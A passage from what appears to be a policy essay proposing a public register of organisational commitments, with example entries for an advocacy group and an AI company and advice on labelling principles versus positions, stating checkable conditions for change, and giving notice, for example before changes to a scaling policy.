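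| January 2027 | Advocacy group's position: we oppose preemption unless federal audits begin on the same day | A federal law that does more than the state laws it would replace | Members and coalition partners, before the bill's sponsor |
| January 2027 | Company's principle: we release no model of this capability without this safeguard | Tests showing that the safeguard is unnecessary, or a named rival's release without it | Staff, customers and evaluators, 60 days before the change |

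The register should label each entry as a principle or a position, so that a group can change its mind about a bill without seeming to break its word. The conditions should be specific enough for outsiders to check, such as "a named rival's release" rather than "if circumstances change", which would allow anything. If a company decides that no rival's behaviour would justify dropping a certain safeguard, it should write that down.

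The last column is for people who have relied on the promise. Sixty days' notice of Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy would have given employees who joined because of the old policy time to argue or leave. A company might sometimes have to act faster, for example after a sudden attack. The register can allow for such emergencies if it also requires a public explanation within days.

An organisation can quietly edit a register it publishes online. To prevent this, it should keep old entries visible and give a copy to an outside body, such as a public archive. When it changes an entry, it should give the actual reason in the new one, even if a senator asked for the change.
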